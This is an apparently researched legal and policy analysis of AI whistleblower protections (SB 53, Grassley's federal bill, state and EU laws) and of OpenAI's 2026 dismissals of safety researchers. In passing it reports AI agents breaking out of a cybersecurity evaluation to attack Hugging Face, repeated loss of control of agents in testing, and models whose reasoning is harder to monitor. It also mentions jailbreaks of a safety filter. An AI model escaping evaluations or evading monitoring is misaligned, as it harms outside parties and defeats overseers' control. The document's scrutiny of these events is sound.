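SB 53 does little to meet the Right to Warn signatories' demand about non-disparagement and vested equity. It forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures, but it does not cover public criticism. SB 53 would allow OpenAI to bring back its lifelong non-disparagement clause, provided that covered employees could still report to officials and managers. It would also allow OpenAI to exclude public critics from tender offers.

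Of the Right to Warn letter's demands, SB 53 comes closest to meeting the one for an anonymous reporting process. Large developers must now have such a process, and the reports must reach their directors. Employees can also contact the attorney general. But SB 53 doesn't clearly give former employees the right to use the company's process, and it doesn't require reports to go to an independent organisation or anyone to verify that the process is anonymous.

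The legislature did not adopt the letter's other two demands. One was for a culture in which staff can criticise their company in public, and the other was for protection when staff publish confidential information after other processes have failed. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when people are in imminent danger.

In other respects the law is stronger than what the signatories asked for. They wanted promises from the companies, and a covered employee can now sue. Their demand for open criticism also allowed an exception for trade secrets, whereas section 1107.1 has no such exception for reports to officials.

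### Whether the limits are justified

Critics object most to how few people can report a danger. LawAI gives one argument for the restriction, that people responsible for safety are best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. This is partly right, since a product engineer may not know that the safety team has already fixed the problem she is worried about. But she may also know things the safety team doesn't, such as a manager's instruction to the product team to switch off a safeguard. And a mistaken report made confidentially to the attorney general would do the company limited harm. The restriction would make more sense if the law also protected disclosures to the press.

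An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but does not have to prove that anyone will die. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstates the burden when she argues that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk will cause at least the required amount of damage.

The 50-person threshold is still poorly chosen. As LawAI observes, the wording suggests that a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report. A careful employee who expects a serious accident with fewer deaths may keep quiet, and nobody can estimate the casualties from a new technology that precisely. Luskin contrasts SB 53 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which has no monetary threshold. The comparison is a little unfair, because Dodd-Frank protects reports of possible legal violations, and SB 53 has no threshold for those either.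 But that doesn't explain why lawmakers chose 50 people for dangers that break no law, and the federal bill Luskin prefers has no such threshold.

She also objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but did lasting harm to people's health. The San Francisco Public Press raises similar concerns about military uses of AI. California has limited power over the federal government, so some exclusion was probably hard to avoid. Under the exclusion, an evaluator who thinks a lawful military use of her company's model is dangerous can't rely on the danger provision, even to warn her own manager.

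Some contractors may still be protected. LawAI suggests that those who work full time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are employees. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their contractors' practices as well as their own, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly responsible as employers. Section 1102.5, as FindLaw reproduces it, counts some businesses that obtain workers through a labour contractor as employers. A red-teamer on an agency's payroll might therefore have grounds to sue the AI company if it punished her for reporting a violation. A self-employed consultant probably would not. Section 1107.1, which covers reports of danger, has no similar wording about labour contractors.

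LawAI adds that SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers' relatives, which matters in the Bay Area because couples there often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 fills part of this gap too, by forbidding an employer to retaliate against an employee because a family member made a report that the section protects. If the evaluator reports a false statement about safety, the company may not retaliate against her husband, who works in its sales department. But if she reports only that a lawful release is dangerous, neither section clearly protects him.

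## The bill in Congress and laws outside California, 2025 to 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave reporters the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter to the SEC in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, four months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The bill is much broader than SB 53. It would protect contractors as well as employees and let them report far smaller dangers. It was still pending in November 2026.

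The bill's connection to the events of 2024 is better documented than SB 53's. A press release from Senator Grassley's office cites his letter to Sam Altman about restrictive NDAs as background to the bill. Brian Schatz, whose office had released the five senators' letter to OpenAI, was one of the bill's five original co-sponsors. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer behind the SEC complaint, chairs the board of the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill. He praised "the brave whistleblowers who published the Right to Warn letter" when he called on Congress to pass it. Another co-sponsor, Chris Coons, explained his support in a 2025 statement from his office, saying that technology companies know much more about the dangers of their products than regulators or the public do, which was also the first point in the Right to Warn signatories' argument.

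### Who could report, and what

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in business who pays such a person for work. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes those covered as workers at AI companies, but the bill has no such limit. A hospital that dismissed a nurse for reporting that its AI diagnostic system broke federal law could also be liable.

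The bill's protection is less certain for people who work for a developer through another firm. If an evaluation company employs a red-teamer, the developer could argue that it is not her employer and that the bill therefore does not stop it from having her taken off the project.

The bill protects reports of three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or beyond the state of the art
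- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

An employee needs only a reasonable belief to be protected. LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the most important part of the bill because the employee does not have to identify a broken law.

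Under this wording, the employee must be reporting the company's failure to respond to a danger, not just the danger itself. A tester who tells her manager about an alarming result on the day she finds it might not be covered, because nobody has yet had time to respond. A court would probably protect her anyway, since the bill plainly encourages internal reports, but SB 53 is better drafted here because it covers the danger itself. The federal list also omits breaches of state law, including SB 53's transparency duties.

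Under the bill in Congress, a whistleblower could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It is unclear whether California's SB 53 protects a report to a member of Congress. Neither the bill nor SB 53 protects a report to a journalist.

### A danger to thirty people

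Suppose a safety tester in San Francisco finds that a new model gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent. She thinks the realistic danger is an attack on one train carriage that might kill or seriously injure 30 people. Executives read her results and release the model without further safeguards, which no law forbids. She calls California's attorney general, and the company fires her.

SB 53's danger provision does not protect her. She is a covered employee, she has chosen a permitted recipient, and the model gives help of a listed kind, but her honest estimate, which would be the company's best defence, falls below the law's threshold of more than 50 people.

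Grassley's bill sets no threshold for harm. It would protect her because thirty casualties on a train are a danger to public safety, her test results make the danger specific, and the executives did nothing about it. It would also protect a freelance contractor who had run the same tests. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

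Her case would be harder if the company had added a filter before release and she thought users could easily get around it. The two sides would then argue about whether the filter was an appropriate response. A record of successful jailbreaks would probably give her a reasonable belief that it was not, though a hunch probably wouldn't be enough.

Sayidali and colleagues cite a case from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this would have struggled to claim that more than 50 lives or $1 billion were at stake. The federal standard would have required her to show only a substantial and specific danger, although she might still have had to explain why a break-in at one company threatened the public.

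### Complaints, remedies and contracts

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not issued a final decision after 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill uses the procedure in the whistleblower statute for aviation workers, including a burden of proof much like California's.

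Legal 500 reports that workers would have six years to bring a claim, which could mislead them because that limit applies only to the lawsuit. A second limit of three years runs from when the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts. Workers can sue only if they have already complained to the Labor Department, and the aviation statute allows 90 days for that complaint. A researcher who spent four months looking for a lawyer before complaining might lose her claim.

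A whistleblower who won a case under the bill would get her job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay she was owed, with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Of these, SB 53 mentions only legal fees. The Labor Department or the court could also order "any other appropriate remedy", which might include restoring lost equity. The bill also bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so it should stop a company from excluding a former employee from a tender offer because she had gone to a regulator. It would not protect her if the company excluded her for criticising it on social media. It also would not pay her a reward, as the SEC's programme can.

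Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and no employer could require a worker to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief. The waiver of claims and the arbitration clause in OpenAI's old exit agreement would therefore not have defeated a claim under the bill.

### What critics would add

Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Grassley's proposal was the strongest so far, but that it left significant gaps and did not address all the pressures that keep AI workers quiet. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (July 2026) proposes changes to the bill.

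The bill would make a waiver of its rights unenforceable, but it would not forbid companies from writing contracts that discourage reports. A departing researcher who believed such a contract and stayed silent would have no retaliation to complain about. AIWI therefore wants the bill to prohibit employers from impeding or discouraging reports, including through confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does. The omission is surprising because the bill's sponsor has complained about NDAs since 2024, and it is probably the most important one to fix.

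AIWI also wants courts or officials to be able to grant an injunction once they find reasonable cause to believe that retaliation has occurred. SB 53 already allows something similar. An explicit power would be safer, though it may be less necessary than it seems, because the aviation procedure lets the Labor Department order a worker's reinstatement while her employer contests the case.

Finally, AIWI would protect public disclosure if internal or external reporting has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. This resembles the most disputed demand in the Right to Warn letter, so it is the amendment most likely to lose votes for the bill.

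### Progress through Congress, to December 2026

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Senator Grassley's office reported in June 2025 that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. The National Whistleblower Center later described it as "active but stalled in committee". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of the House version, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*.

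In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but the original bill already covered them.

The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to AI whistleblowers. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 on whether to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. By early November the Senate had still not taken up the bill, so it had not voted on the amendment. The House had passed its own version, and the two chambers were expected to negotiate a compromise before the end of the year. In late November lawmakers were still trying to attach rules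 on chip exports to that compromise, so there was still time to add whistleblower protections. No public agreement to add them had emerged.

Grassley also tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can block it. The attempt failed, and no public account identifies an objector or gives a reason, so the failure is poor evidence of how many senators oppose the bill.

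Other disputes that month show that a senator might object for tactical reasons. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* describes how Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close election, sought unanimous consent for a bill on data centres. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, proposed his own bill instead, and Ohio's other senator objected to it. Grassley's bill may have met a similar objection, but that is a guess.

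Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The next Congress may be more favourable, because Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and three of the bill's original co-sponsors are Democrats. President Trump is a bigger obstacle. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that he thinks existing powers over technology companies are adequate, which suggests that he would not sign new rules for AI. He might see protection for workers differently, and he would find it harder to veto the defence bill than a separate bill about AI.

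### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two other states with frontier AI laws already protect workers who report some dangers that break no law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower chapter like SB 53's, but since January 2022 section 740 of the state's Labor Law has covered employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, but employees there need not depend on it, because since January 2025 the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected those who report such dangers in good faith to a government agency or a supervisor. The tester who expected 30 casualties would be better protected in New York or Chicago than in San Francisco, where most frontier developers are.

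In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The directive has no general protection for reports of dangers that break no law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignored a safety tester's results might well be breaking the law. The tester could then report a breach, whereas in California the same conduct might be legal.

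### The risk that Congress displaces SB 53

Grassley's bill contains no clause overriding state law, so on its own it would add to SB 53. Other federal proposals could remove protections through pre-emption, Congress's power to override state law on a subject.

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI with Elizabeth Warren in 2024, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft would block state laws on how developers build AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI and keep their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into separate bills and put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office said that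 the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

That leaves open what would happen to SB 53's whistleblower sections. They are part of the Labor Code and govern how a company treats its staff, not how it builds models, so employees could reasonably argue that the sections survive. Companies could reply that Congress meant to replace SB 53 as a whole. The general whistleblower statutes in New York and Illinois look safer because they apply to every industry.

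SB 53's protections could also shrink without a repeal. Employees may report breaches of its transparency duties, but they would have none to report if federal law replaced those duties. Section 1102.5 would fill much of this gap, since it also covers violations of federal law, and the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report incidents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Employees would therefore have more federal rules to cite, and an official would have the power to act on their warnings.

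The right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law has no such substitute in California. If pre-emption removed that right before Congress passed something like Grassley's bill, a tester in San Francisco would have no more protection for such a report than she had in early 2024. Sayidali and colleagues report that the Great American AI Act draft included its own whistleblower protections, so her position would depend largely on whether Congress passes them together with the pre-emption.

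In September, Reuters reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a similar idea, a bill that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Klobuchar had also co-sponsored Grassley's bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

The danger to SB 53 had eased somewhat by December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to pre-empt only state laws that were less stringent, and might proceed without Obernolte. SB 53's whistleblower sections would probably survive that version if Congress enacted nothing comparable. If Congress also enacted Grassley's protections, a court might struggle to decide which law was more stringent. The federal law would cover smaller dangers and more people, but only California's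 would require an anonymous reporting process.

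## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI as a test of the protections

OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, and three safety researchers around the end of September. All four had raised safety concerns at work. OpenAI says this was not why it dismissed them. No court has ruled on either case, so it is possible to say what each side would have to prove but not which is right.

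### The executive who opposed a product launch

The executive had objected to the launch of an "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. She lost her job within weeks. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies the allegation.

The timing looks suspicious, but a senior safety executive probably objects to product plans often, so a dismissal for any reason might come a few weeks after an objection. An employer also has to act on a credible complaint of discrimination, whoever it concerns. Nobody can judge this complaint without seeing the evidence.

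Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. In California, a bigger problem for her may have been whether her report was a protected disclosure. It would have been if she had told a manager that the launch would break a law protecting children, and had reasonable cause to believe it. The state would then have presumed retaliation because the dismissal came within 90 days of the report, and OpenAI would have needed clear and convincing evidence to the contrary.

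If she argued only that the launch would be bad for children, section 1102.5 would not protect her. SB 53's danger provision would not cover that argument either, because an adult mode does not involve weapons, crimes committed autonomously by an AI, or loss of control of one. OpenAI's policy has protected good-faith concerns about lawful products since 12 January, but she may have objected before then, and she probably could not enforce the policy in court.

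### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on AI safety at OpenAI. All three had contributed to a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Researchers can read it to catch a model that is planning to cheat or escape its controls. The paper recommended that companies preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

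Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

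Korbak knew Greenblatt through different work. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let the testing organisation METR conduct a limited investigation and made Korbak the technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property.

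On 1 September The Information claimed that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began to investigate the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was the leaker and wanted to read what the three had written to him on Signal. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

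Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source. They argued that they had no motive, since the article had undermined their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits.

### Two accounts of the reasons

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI initially said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). The researchers posted their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In the reply, which Financial Express reproduced in full, OpenAI's research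 leaders cited "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a reason orally but no written explanation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes Balesni as saying that the company accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He calls the dismissals "pretextual". Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. He points out in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that talking to METR was his job.

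Wang says OpenAI told her she had lost her job for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. By her account, she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did nothing. Her phone mixed the two inboxes, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved Signal, but that Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access itself. That is hard to reconcile with the reason she says she heard, unless OpenAI objects to something else she did. The researchers mention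 a rumour that one or more of them shared a memo written for the board, but they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised the rumour with them.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI tolerated dissent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did, but "very happy" that he could say so. Wang and 393 of her colleagues had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, so signing it is unlikely to explain her dismissal. But she was more prominent than most of them, having coined the term "pacing" for the idea.

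OpenAI's vague explanation counts against it. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a good reason to withhold details from reporters but not from the people it dismissed. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. Still, employers who expect a lawsuit often put as little as possible in writing, so silence is only weak evidence of a pretext.

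On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

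These are the right questions, but the letter is not evidence for either side. It described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers", and Casar had said much the same on the day the news broke, before they had given their account. He had also recently proposed a law to pause the development of advanced AI.

No reply from OpenAI had become public by early December. Members of the minority party cannot compel one, but *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

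### Whether the researchers made a protected disclosure

If the three worked in California, where OpenAI is based, they were very probably covered employees under SB 53, since the law would protect hardly anyone if it excluded people in their jobs. Korbak had helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested models for misalignment. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

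A bigger problem is that neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a report to METR, Redwood Research or Greenblatt, however serious the danger. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job because OpenAI had invited METR in, but that did not make METR a permitted recipient. Any claim would therefore have to rest on what the researchers told people inside the company.

| What the researcher did, by their own account | Could it be a protected disclosure? |
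|---|---|
| Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive | Possibly. At least one of them probably had authority over him, but he would have to show that he was reporting a danger or a violation. |
| Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access | Possibly, but wanting a better investigation is not obviously a report of a danger or a violation. |
| Balesni sent Greenblatt the proposal without company secrets | No. Greenblatt was an outsider. |
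| Korbak messaged Greenblatt about the Hugging Face investigation | No, for the same reason. |
| Wang told an executive that she had opened a sensitive email | No. She was reporting her own mistake. |
| Wang signed the petition to slow AI development | No. It was a public appeal. |
| All three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees in October | It came too late to be a reason for the dismissals. |

To be protected even for the internal warnings, the researchers would need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They could argue that a model is more likely to evade its developer's control if nobody can read its reasoning. Evading control is one of the dangers SB 53 lists, and OpenAI's agents had just escaped a test. Pachocki himself had called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile" and said it was getting worse.

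OpenAI could answer that a proposal for companies to avoid certain designs is a policy recommendation, not information about a danger. It could also argue that harm on the scale SB 53 requires was not foreseeable, because nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face attack. Much would depend on whether Astra already used such a design, as The Information claimed. If it did, the researchers could say they had warned about something the company was already doing.

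They would have a stronger claim to protection if they had complained that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, because no casualty threshold applies to reports of those violations. The House Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, described a warning that might have qualified. Months before the attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The two employees may have no connection with the three OpenAI dismissed.

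### What each side would have to prove

If a court decided that Balesni's conversations with the board member and the executive were protected, he would have to show that they more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. If he did, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for a legitimate, independent reason.

Balesni's account of the exit call might hurt his case. The law does not protect speaking to outside safety organisations, so OpenAI could offer the accusation that he was "speaking too much" to them as its legitimate reason for dismissing him, even though most people would hear it as an admission that OpenAI had punished him for caring about safety. The researchers could therefore be right that they lost their jobs for working with outside safety experts and still lose in court. Balesni would do better to prove that OpenAI had authorised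 the contact, then ask the court to infer that the stated reason was false and that his internal campaign was the real one.

The disappearing messages may leave OpenAI unable to show what the researchers told Greenblatt, which is a problem because OpenAI has to meet the higher standard of proof. The researchers may also be unable to show that the messages were harmless, though Greenblatt could testify. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If so, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated them as a breach of trust in this case.

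Evidence about their colleagues might be more useful. Balesni did not write the August proposal alone, and security staff interviewed other people about the leak. If his co-authors have kept their jobs, the proposal was probably not the reason for his dismissal. If OpenAI kept other employees who used Signal with outsiders in the same way but never argued for limits on new designs, his claim of a pretext would look much stronger.

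Wang would have the hardest case to bring under these statutes. Her best-known advocacy was public, and she says the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her involved email. She would first have to identify a protected report she made inside the company.

By early December 2026, no lawsuit or settlement by any of the three had become public. A case against another developer, xAI, may reach judgment sooner. A former engineer sued the company in a California state court in June, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about the safety and discriminatory bias of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now runs an AI safety think tank.

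### What the 2024 letter would have protected

The Right to Warn signatories wanted employees to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR is close to what they described. SB 53 includes no such organisation among its recipients, and that omission may matter more in this case than the casualty threshold.

Balesni says he raised his concern with OpenAI's leaders before he sent anything to Greenblatt, and that he first removed the company's secrets from what he sent. Under the letter's principles, OpenAI could not have punished him for that. Someone who described Astra's design to The Information would be harder to defend, because the design of a new model is an obvious trade secret. But the letter's demand about confidential information was loosely worded, so the leaker might argue that the public needed to know the model was harder to monitor.

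In 2024 Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that colleagues would stop trusting safety researchers who claimed a right to disclose secrets. OpenAI's research leaders made a similar point in October 2026, writing that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust". The dismissals may also have damaged staff's trust in the company. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but he is probably at least partly right, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same.

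OpenAI may have said so little for a tactical reason. Mowshowitz recalls that the company told Leopold Aschenbrenner explicitly why it was dismissing him, and that this made OpenAI look worse.

### The attorney general's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The suit accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The heading of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which comes from the Labor Code. Press accounts of the suit describe security failures and deceptive statements, not retaliation. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business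 practices in general, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains, so the state could perhaps add a retaliation claim later.

The suit could still help future whistleblowers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If that is unlawful, an employee who tells her manager that the company monitors its tests less closely than it claims is reporting a violation of a state statute. Section 1102.5 would protect her regardless of how many people might die. Now that the attorney general has made the same accusation, she could also more easily show that she had reasonable cause to believe it.

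LawAI worried that the attorney general had no clear mandate to act on a danger that broke no law. Bonta is now trying to use two broad, older laws for roughly that purpose, though no court has yet accepted his theory.

He also seems to need information from insiders. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. But his lawyers, in the complaint as quoted by The Vanguard USA, dismiss the company's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, disputes this account. In Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, he calls the company's response to the incident "extensive and transparent" and complains that Bonta has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

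### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. They argued that the company had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during it, and that Korbak had followed the rules that existed at the time.

In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, equipment and internal systems. It adopted a rule that its employees should share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category, such as "model architectures" (the internal designs of models), which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak.

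Under a rule like that, Korbak would have known that he could talk freely to METR about how the agents had behaved. Balesni would have gained less, because his concern was about architectures, which the rule excludes. The exclusion covers the subject on which the three most wanted outside scrutiny, though it is understandable, since a new design could be very valuable to a competitor. Anthropic could partly address this by letting staff tell METR that a new design hides more of a model's reasoning, without explaining how the design works.

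OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In a statement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promised them access to source code, training data, unreleased versions of its models and discussions with its researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but does not think the terms meet Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the kind of access employees have.

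The terms for Apollo, which Balesni helped to found, restrict its conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

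OpenAI replied to critics that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The restrictions are more reasonable for an audit than for a whistleblowing channel, because Apollo's task is to test particular claims about OpenAI's models. But they make Apollo poorly suited to receiving complaints about the company. An employee who wanted to warn the assessors that OpenAI had misled them would have to identify herself to OpenAI before she could explain her concern. SB 53 would not protect her for approaching the assessors, so she would be safer calling the attorney general.
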